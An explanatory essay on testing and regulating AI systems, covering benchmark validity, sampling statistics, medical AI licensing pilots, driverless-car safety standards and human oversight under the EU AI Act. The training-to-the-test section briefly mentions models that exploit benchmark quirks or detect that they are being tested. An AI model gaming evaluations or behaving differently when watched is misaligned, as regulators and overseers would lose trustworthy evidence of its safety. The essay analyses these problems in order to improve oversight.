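Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 tries counts as failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, a single-try score of 97.8% would mean getting all 16 tries right on only about 70% of questions (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Testers can find and list the questions that a model always fails, but a single try will often miss the ones it fails only sometimes.

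A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others. A person who gets one such question wrong through ignorance would tend to get its variants wrong too, so an examiner can learn a lot from one answer. A model's answer, right or wrong, is weaker evidence of how it will do on other questions.

The study does not show that models are less reliable than people. The people who tried the original questions scored 91%, lower than the best models, and nobody asked them to answer each question repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of the models used for selection had answered wrongly, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary work.

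The study found that models and people struggle with different tasks. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds of question, though questions written to trip models may exaggerate the contrast. An exam for AI would therefore need to test skills that examiners take for granted in doctors. Different models also shared some weaknesses. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so a second opinion from another company's model might not have helped.

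### What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as anxiety directly and must infer them from answers to questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks. Scores can mislead because a model saw the questions during training, because the answer key is wrong, or because a company published only its best results. Even changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score substantially.

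Psychologists often test for an underlying ability by checking whether scores on related tests rise and fall together. Kearns finds that this method misleads when researchers apply it directly to language models, because the "ability" it finds is mostly the size of the model. A school that tested all its pupils from age 5 to 15 would have the same problem. Reading and arithmetic scores would rise together because older children are better at both, which would not show that a ten-year-old who reads well can also do sums. Kearns also finds that a statistical model that treats size separately predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than existing methods do, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

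Mancoridis and colleagues tested an inference teachers routinely make, that someone who can define a concept can use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94% of the definitions right. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged just over a quarter of the examples they had to classify, and failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. All seven models are well over a year old, and today's would probably do much better, but the experiment still shows that a model can give this combination of answers, which would be bizarre in a student.

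Medical exams have a similar weakness. A written question usually supplies the facts that matter, whereas a patient may leave out the important one and talk at length about something else. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, found that irrelevant details lowered their accuracy. The models also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings hardly predicted whether they would succeed. A doctor's licence covers a wide range of work partly because a good doctor knows when to call a specialist. There is much less reason to trust a model with such a wide range of work when it judges its own limits so poorly.

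### Crash tests, drug doses and a talking toy

If Stanovsky and colleagues are right that test results cannot support predictions without a causal theory, choosing better questions will not solve the problem. Their first example is the crash test, which American regulators run mainly at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h). Force equals mass times acceleration, so a slower crash puts less force on the same car, and a car that protects its passengers at the test speed should also protect them at lower speeds. One test therefore supports conclusions about thousands of slower crashes that nobody has staged.

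Their second example is a drug whose dose depends on body weight:

dose = patient's weight × dose per kilogram

If weight affects how the body absorbs a drug, researchers know to include patients of different weights in their trials. They can then apply the results to future patients of similar weight.

Deep learning offers no theory of which features of a request matter. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy to check that it refuses dangerous requests from children. In the test, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refuses whenever it hears "help" gets a perfect score, but would still answer a child who said "provide instructions for building a bomb". Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave later.

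The toy example shows that a test can be badly misleading when the tester chooses the questions and they share a feature the model can exploit, but it does not show that every test is misleading. Drug regulation also supports Stanovsky and colleagues' case less well than crash testing does. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without an accepted explanation of how the drugs worked, relying on results in earlier, similar patients. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulators often work with imperfect theories, but much medical evidence needs very little theory.

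### What a random sample can show

A regulator could draw the questions at random from real use instead of choosing them. If it randomly samples 3,000 real requests to the toy, the toy's performance on them is evidence about its performance on other requests from the same children, even if nobody understands the network. Mancoridis and colleagues also accept this principle. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same pool, though not necessarily on anything else.

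Suppose that the toy gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

A shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
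|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trials cannot show that. A test long enough for a person can also be much too short for a model, because a doctor who made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000 might make two or three a year, while a model with the same rate would make 10,000 over ten million uses.

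Random sampling is weak at detecting rare harms. Three thousand clean trials are useful evidence about how often a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, but almost no evidence about a failure that kills someone once in a million uses. Random sampling also provides little evidence about small groups of users. If 1% of patients are pregnant, 3,000 trials include only about 30 pregnant patients. Even if all 30 of those trials are clean, the failure rate for pregnant patients could still be almost 10%.

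Sampling also fails when the use changes. A company may test a toy in English-speaking homes and then sell it elsewhere, and users who find a system reliable at one task tend to try it on others, as the participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment did. Attackers look for requests that cause failures, so a random sample of ordinary requests is poor evidence of how a system will handle theirs. Even if the users stay the same, an update can change the model. A good causal theory is most valuable in these cases, because testers can use it to predict which changes matter.

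Training to the test is harder to detect. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that developers who keep changing a model until it passes will end up with one that exploits quirks of the benchmark, and that this has happened even when the questions were secret. Repeated attempts can also produce a pass by luck alone. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 versions with that failure rate, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A regulator who sees only the successful version would be badly misled. Requiring developers to register every attempt in advance would help, but it would not address models that detect they are being tested.

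For a fixed model doing a fixed job, several thousand randomly chosen cases from that job support a modest statistical claim about its future behaviour. Stanovsky and colleagues are therefore wrong that no benchmark can indicate future behaviour, but they are right about most of the benchmarks in use, which are not random samples of anyone's work. A large sample of the actual work is better evidence about an AI system than the few ingenious questions that examiners of people have good reason to prefer.

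### Licensing medical AI

American legislators are already deciding how much evidence to ask for. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that states introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July. The states have no agreed standard of accuracy. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a system that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knows.

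The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would license AI as a provider of care and require insurance comparable to malpractice cover. A company would hold the licence, and its AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September version, which would give a new company a provisional licence for two years, and a full one once its performance is at least as good as a reasonably prudent human provider's. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 but did not pass them.

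The standard for a full licence is at least measurable. If a prudent clinician made a serious mistake in one prescription renewal in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 randomly chosen renewals without such a mistake to show at 95% confidence that its system was no worse. That result would cover only renewals, so the company would need separate evidence for diagnosis and each other kind of work. The automatic provisional licence is harder to defend, because it could put a system into practice before anyone outside the company had checked it.

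The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for American doctors, says in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI cannot have a physician's licence. Its framework of October 2026 would authorise an AI system for a "defined clinical capacity", according to Nonalgorithmic. The AMA has an interest in protecting doctors' work, just as the Cicero bill's cap on damages for some companies suits the AI industry. But narrow authorisation fits the experimental evidence better than a broad licence does. A broad licence makes sense for doctors because a doctor who has some medical abilities usually has the others, and nobody has shown that this is true of AI models to the same degree.

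Narrow authorisation is slow, as a pilot in Utah shows. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions, but not to prescribe anything new, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. Utah waived the laws that would have forbidden the scheme, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In the first of three phases, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request, and Tanner found that the pilot was still in this phase in November.

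The first phase is much closer to a random sample of real work than any exam, because the practitioner's decision provides a comparison for every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports results after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and where the system and the clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as no more than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

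These results are encouraging but limited, because the company rated its own disagreements and three months is too short to reveal some kinds of harm. Anderson gives the example of a patient whose dose needs adjusting because their blood tests have changed since the last prescription. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter of 20 April, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment and recommending that the scheme be suspended. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). If the board is right, a system could follow the renewal guidelines perfectly and still fail at the job, and more trials would not fix this problem of construct validity.

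ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added three more pilots in October, covering first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's acne service has its own three stages of physician review, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Separate reviews are sensible, since Doctronic's record with renewals is hardly evidence about a different system that chooses a patient's first treatment.

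Regulators could withdraw any of these permissions, but a board might hesitate to switch off a widely used model because thousands of patients could lose care overnight. The licensing proposal that Penn LDI published would partly address this by allowing each hospital's own committee to withdraw a model's permission for one function, or deactivate the model locally, if its results fell below a set threshold.

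Licence renewal is also harder for AI systems than for people. A doctor who renews a licence is the same person with more experience, but an updated model is, for statistical purposes, a new candidate. Its predecessor's 3,000 clean cases may no longer apply. Requiring a new trial after every update would discourage small corrections, including ones that make the system safer. If regulators exempted minor updates, they would need a way to identify them, and the size of a change to the training data is a poor predictor of how much the model's behaviour will change.

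## The competent human driver as a safety standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the Secretary of State for Transport to authorise a vehicle to drive itself on public roads if it can do so "safely and legally". Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

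The Act compares the vehicle with a human driver only to set the level of care. A regulated company, rather than the vehicle, is responsible for making sure that the vehicle keeps meeting that standard. Parliament therefore avoided the problems of intention and employment that arise when courts treat a machine as a wrongdoer.

### Britain's draft principles

The Law Commissions, which review the law for Parliament, consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers in their final report of January 2022. When the government of the day proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed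 it.

The current government put its draft out for consultation from 17 June to 9 September 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. anticipate, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group;
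7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits it was designed for;
10. suit the territory where it will operate.

When a company compares its vehicles with people, the tenth principle also requires the data to come from similar places and to represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

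The Act allows a higher standard than the careful and competent driver. Some respondents wanted one because a machine never gets tired or drunk, and a survey by the consultancy DG Cities suggested that a higher standard could increase public support. The Department for Transport decided against it because nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and because going beyond international rules might delay vehicles that would save lives. It also pointed out that careful and competent drivers are already better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

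The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected this because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Crash statistics also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road.

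Once vehicles are in use, the Secretary of State must report every year on how the fleet performs against the principles and the Act's two aims. The Act provides powers to demand data and impose sanctions, but the department has not yet chosen the measures it will use.

ITS UK, an industry body, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its response by early December. Lightwood, the responsible minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final statement would come before it in 2027. The law firm CMS expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027.

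### The international rules

On 24 June 2026, a week after the British consultation opened, a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles. The draft required safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", almost the same wording as the British Act.

The UNECE regulation puts more weight on how the manufacturer shows that its system is safe. The company has to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, the regulation sets no single performance figure. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that manufacturers must have audited safety procedures,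 test credibly, monitor their vehicles in service and fit them with data recorders. A driving examiner does not check how a learner was taught, but a manufacturer's procedures are worth checking because they affect every vehicle it sells and every later update.

In Britain, a vehicle will first need type approval, which will include the UNECE requirements, and then authorisation under the British principles. Under one of the two treaties that contain the new UNECE rules, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that treaty but have endorsed the rules. UNECE expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

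### Driving well and causing less harm

"As safe as a careful and competent driver" can mean that a vehicle behaves as a good driver would, or that a fleet of such vehicles causes no more harm per mile than good drivers do. The first meaning has a long history in Britain, where the offence of careless driving is defined as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The aims of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are closer to the second.

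The draft principles concern how vehicles behave. The Department for Transport assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. Two British agencies have accordingly adapted the framework used by driving examiners to assess self-driving vehicles. For one type of system, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter comparison, with a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

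The assumption is reasonable for people, for the same reasons that a short exam can show competence. For a machine, it can fail in either direction. Suppose that good drivers would seriously injure 100 people over some distance and a driverless fleet would injure 20 over the same distance, five of them because the vehicles do not recognise a person lying in the road. The fleet easily passes the statistical test, but an examiner who saw one of those five incidents would fail the vehicle at once.

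Something like this happened in San Francisco in 2023, though nobody had shown that the fleet was safer than human drivers. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car then dragged the pedestrian, which probably made the injuries worse. Most human drivers would have guessed that someone was under the car. The crash helped to end Cruise's programme.

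A regulator who applied only the behavioural test might ban the imaginary fleet and accept 80 additional serious injuries, while one who looked only at the total might never investigate the five. Even rare odd errors deserve attention, because every vehicle with the same software may share them and they could become common in a new city. The best response is usually to correct the fault or restrict where the vehicles drive. The draft allows for this, since ministers could use the principles to judge a particular collision after the vehicle is in service.

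The assumption can also fail when vehicles drive well in every test, because testing may miss a rare fault that then recurs across a large fleet. Even legal driving can cause problems if it surprises drivers behind. One respondent to the department's earlier call for evidence warned that very cautious vehicles might provoke people to drive more aggressively.

### Driverless crash rates

Waymo, an American company, runs the largest driverless taxi service with good public data. The most recent large independent comparison of its cars with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four urban areas.

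The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. American companies had to report almost any contact involving a driverless vehicle, including minor scrapes that people would rarely report, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the incidents, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

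Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle. They were also 40% less likely to be hit from behind, but that result is compatible with no difference. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate, based on only two crashes, was slightly higher than the human rate.

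Waymo publishes newer and much larger figures of its own, which now cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Human benchmark | Crashes reported to police in the same urban areas | Crashes reported to police in the same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most |
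| Crashes that injured anyone | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | No separate estimate | 95% fewer |

Waymo's vehicles had about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. Other researchers can check most of this comparison because Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies the federal crash reports it used.

Both comparisons leave out motorways, and neither can adjust for everything that makes one journey riskier than another. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. But crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less frequent in Waymo's figures, and airbags do not depend on passengers in the way injuries do, so empty cars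 cannot explain the whole difference.

These comparisons are with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, while the British standard is a careful and competent driver. No one knows the crash rate of careful drivers, because no agency records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Even so, the reductions are so large that Waymo very probably meets the statistical reading of the British standard for injuries on the American streets where it operates. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes would be no safer than careful drivers only if their serious crash rate were one-twentieth of the average, which is hard to believe because careless drivers still hit careful ones.

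This conclusion does not extend to other companies, most of which publish little or nothing about their mileage, or to road and weather conditions in which Waymo's cars have not driven. American investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The fleet's crash rate does not show whether that car approached the school as a careful driver would have.

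### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the harm that matters most, and they are rare enough to make the statistical reading very hard to apply. The shortcut for trials without a failure, three divided by their number, works for miles as well. If deaths happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−λN). Setting it at 5% gives the distance that a fleet needs:

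N = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

A machine needs a longer record to match human drivers as they become safer. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a rate often used for American roads, N is about 250 million miles. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which raises N to 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

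A single death lengthens the test considerably, whoever was at fault.

| Deaths so far | Million miles needed at 1.2 | At 1.10 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 272 | 303 |
| 1 | 395 | 431 | 479 |
| 2 | 525 | 572 | 636 |

Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have only about a 55% chance of completing 272 million miles without a death. A fleet 20% safer than people would need to drive roughly six billion miles to have a 50% chance of proving that it was any safer than they are.

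Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance a fleet with no deaths would need to show that it is safer than the national average for human drivers, but the match means little. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small to detect a significant difference. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes motorways and country roads. On the streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle separately. At that rate, a fleet would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had none in the study's 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of driving that far without one.

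Even a fleet driving five million miles a week would need about a year to cover 272 million miles, and the developer would have updated the software by then. Waymo pools the results from all its software versions and relies on a safety case to decide whether each new one is ready. Its crash record is therefore better evidence about the company's methods than about the current version.

The arithmetic supports the British decision not to set a numerical target at authorisation, but it is a weaker reason to omit one from the annual reviews. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in nearly 70 times as many non-fatal injury crashes as fatal ones. At those rates, a fleet as safe as Waymo's would probably show a significant reduction in injuries after about five million miles. Ministers could therefore set a target for injuries long before there was enough data to assess deaths.

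### What makes the standard workable on roads

Driving is a bounded task. A car can steer, accelerate, brake and signal, and ten short principles cover most of what people want from it. Authorisation can also limit it to certain places and conditions. A general-purpose model may be asked to draft a contract, explain a blood test and write software, so it would have to be compared with a competent lawyer, doctor and programmer. For some uses, there is no human to compare it with. For example, there is no record of how a careful person behaves when thousands of copies of that person work at once, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

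Driving also has a measured human crash rate, because police forces and highway agencies have counted crashes and miles for decades. Even so, researchers had to read hundreds of reports to make a fair comparison. No similar record of human performance exists for most of what a language model does. Nobody knows how often friends, colleagues or professionals give harmful advice, and there is no obvious equivalent of a mile, because conversations range from a single question to a week's work.

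A crash is hard to miss because it leaves damaged cars and injured people, and usually somebody who wants to make a claim. But a patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice may get worse weeks later and never connect the two, and a flaw in computer code can go unnoticed for years. If most of the harm is invisible, a low recorded rate may only mean that nobody looked for it. The harm from a crash is also limited, so an average over many crashes describes a fleet fairly well. An average describes a model much less well if one successful attack on a hospital's network could outweigh millions of harmless conversations.

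Some narrow uses of AI come close to these conditions. In Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions, the task is fixed, each of the system's decisions can be compared with a clinician's, and the clinician has a chance to catch errors. A prudent-clinician standard could work there much as the careful-driver standard does on the road, provided that someone follows the patients long enough to see harms that take longer to appear.

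## Human supervision of AI decisions

In Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions, a clinician still has to approve every request. This is one form of human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Professions have long let beginners do risky work in a similar way.

A senior doctor's check on a junior's prescriptions works because the senior knows more about the job, recognises most mistakes, has time to read everything that matters and can stop a prescription before the patient takes the drug.

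A hospital cannot count on any of this when an AI system does the junior's work. If the system has permission to send prescriptions straight to a pharmacy, for example, the senior may learn of an error only after a patient has come to harm.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The main rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the Act's term for developers) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties, which include choosing the overseers and suspending a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The two articles cover some of the senior doctor's advantages much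 better than others.

| What makes a senior's check work | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the job | Overseers have competence and training, and can understand the system's abilities and limits | Whether they must be able to do the task themselves |
| Recognising errors | Overseers can interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias | How they are to spot an error that looks plausible |
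| Having time | Deployers give overseers the "necessary support" | How many cases one person may check in an hour |
| Being able to intervene | Overseers have authority, can override an output and can halt the system safely | What to do when the system acts faster than a person can |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A nurse with 300 alerts to clear in a shift will accept most of them, even if she understands automation bias well. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, lists time, information, independence, knowledge and authority among the things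 a clinician needs to challenge a system.

The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and a false match in those settings can do some of the worst damage.

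All of this will be difficult to enforce. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 sets a standard for overseers' capability, and that a system's output doesn't show whether its overseer could have caught an error. A regulator can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but that is poor evidence that the person would notice a mistake.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It also weakened a general duty on AI literacy, so companies must now take measures to support their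 staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a company sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption suits a lift or a pump better than a learned system, because a small amount of further training can greatly change a model's behaviour while its design stays almost the same.

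### How people handle a machine's mistakes

One of the most useful experiments for judging Article 14 comes from sports medicine. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), 40 clinicians each read 200 knee MRI scans to decide whether a ligament had torn. They read every scan twice, at least 14 days apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. This crossover design is valuable partly because it shows what each clinician would have decided alone.

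With the AI system's help, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The clinicians still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these mistakes, or 45.5%, the clinician had been right without the AI but accepted its wrong diagnosis. Bauer cites the 45.5% figure as evidence of exactly the kind of failure that Article 14 addresses but cannot prevent.

The same data also show benefits of oversight. The AI system was wrong in about 9% of the readings, but the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in two-thirds of those. They erred in only about 0.7% of the readings where the system was right. Together they had an error rate of 3.6%, compared with about 9% for the system alone and 12.8% for the clinicians alone. Automation bias accounted for a large share of the remaining errors partly because the system had helped prevent so many others.

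Wang and colleagues showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses, displayed the system's confidence beside each answer and warned them not to rely on the system completely. An awareness rule could not reasonably demand more, yet the bias was still strong. When clinicians had answered correctly on their own and the system was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 24% of the time. When the system was right, they did so only 0.4% of the time, so ordinary inconsistency explains very little of the switching. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the system had misled them.

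Experts were also susceptible, but they stood to gain and lose less. Specialists improved from 96.5% to 98.2%, while orthopaedic doctors without training in sports medicine improved from 79.0% to 95.5%. The orthopaedic doctors also cut their reading time from about 16 seconds a scan to nine. Some of that saving is presumably the efficiency hospitals buy such systems for, and some comes from doctors checking less.

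*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which overseers did far worse. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
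|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment used a fictional product that was wrong 30% of the time, and few hospitals would keep a real one with that error rate. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many errors reach patients. It is better evidence that people can stop checking after a run of good answers, and that long experience only partly protects them from this.

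Human overseers can also introduce bias. In some conditions of a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, showing people an algorithm's risk score widened the racial disparity in their decisions about defendants awaiting trial, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest summary of the older research, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two also tended to reduce performance when the AI system was better than the person and to improve it when the person was better.

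Outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone is a demanding test, and a human-AI combination can fail it while still being safer than the doctor who previously worked alone. But it is the right test for a rule that requires people to check a system that already outperforms them, and the average result on it is discouraging.

Those experiments may have given people too little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses them and finds that most did not tell participants how their decisions had turned out. Where participants did get this feedback, the human–AI combinations performed somewhat better. Explanations of the AI system's reasoning were associated with better results when participants also got feedback, and with worse results when they did not. The studies also differed in many other ways, so this does not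 prove that feedback caused the improvement. The finding fits the case of the senior doctor, who learned to recognise errors by finding out what happened to patients.

### When checking makes the results worse

Whether an overseer helps depends on three rates. Let e be the share of cases the AI system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. The final error rate is

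e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose the system errs in 2% of cases, and the overseer corrects half of these errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs. The final error rate is 1% + 0.98% = 1.98%, a net reduction of one error per 5,000 cases. If a new version of the system errs in only 1% of cases and the overseer performs as before, oversight raises the error rate from 1% to 1.49%, because wrong overrides now outnumber corrections.

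The turning point comes where the errors corrected equal the errors added:

e = w / (c + w)

This overseer's turning point is a system error rate of 1.96%. The clinicians in the knee study corrected about 67% of errors and spoiled about 0.7% of correct answers, so their turning point was roughly 1%. They were very useful with a system that was wrong 9% of the time, but if they had behaved the same way with one that was wrong 0.5% of the time, they would have made its results worse.

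One remedy is to make overriding harder. The last column of the next table assumes that an override takes effect only if two people independently agree on it. Together they correct a quarter of the errors (0.5 × 0.5) but wrongly override only one correct output in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

| AI system alone | With one overseer | If two overseers must agree to override |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.90% | 7.51% |
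| 2% | 1.98% | 1.51% |
| 1% | 1.49% | 0.76% |
| 0.1% | 1.05% | 0.08% |

Two overseers are better than one only when the system is good. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches reverses this, because either person can block a match. If each of them independently notices half of the false matches, only a quarter get through, but together they also reject about 2% of the true ones. That is a sensible trade when a false match could put an innocent person in a police cell. However, the two checks are unlikely to be fully independent, since both people see the same suggestion from the system.

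The formula treats all errors as equally bad. In the example with a 1% error rate, the overseer adds about two errors for every one corrected. Checking is still worthwhile if the AI system's errors are more than about twice as harmful as the overseer's. This might be true if the system sometimes prescribes a fatal dose and the overseer's mistakes only delay a renewal. The formula also holds c constant, which probably overstates the benefit of checking, because people find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. An overseer who catches half of a mediocre system's errors may catch a smaller share of a good system's errors.

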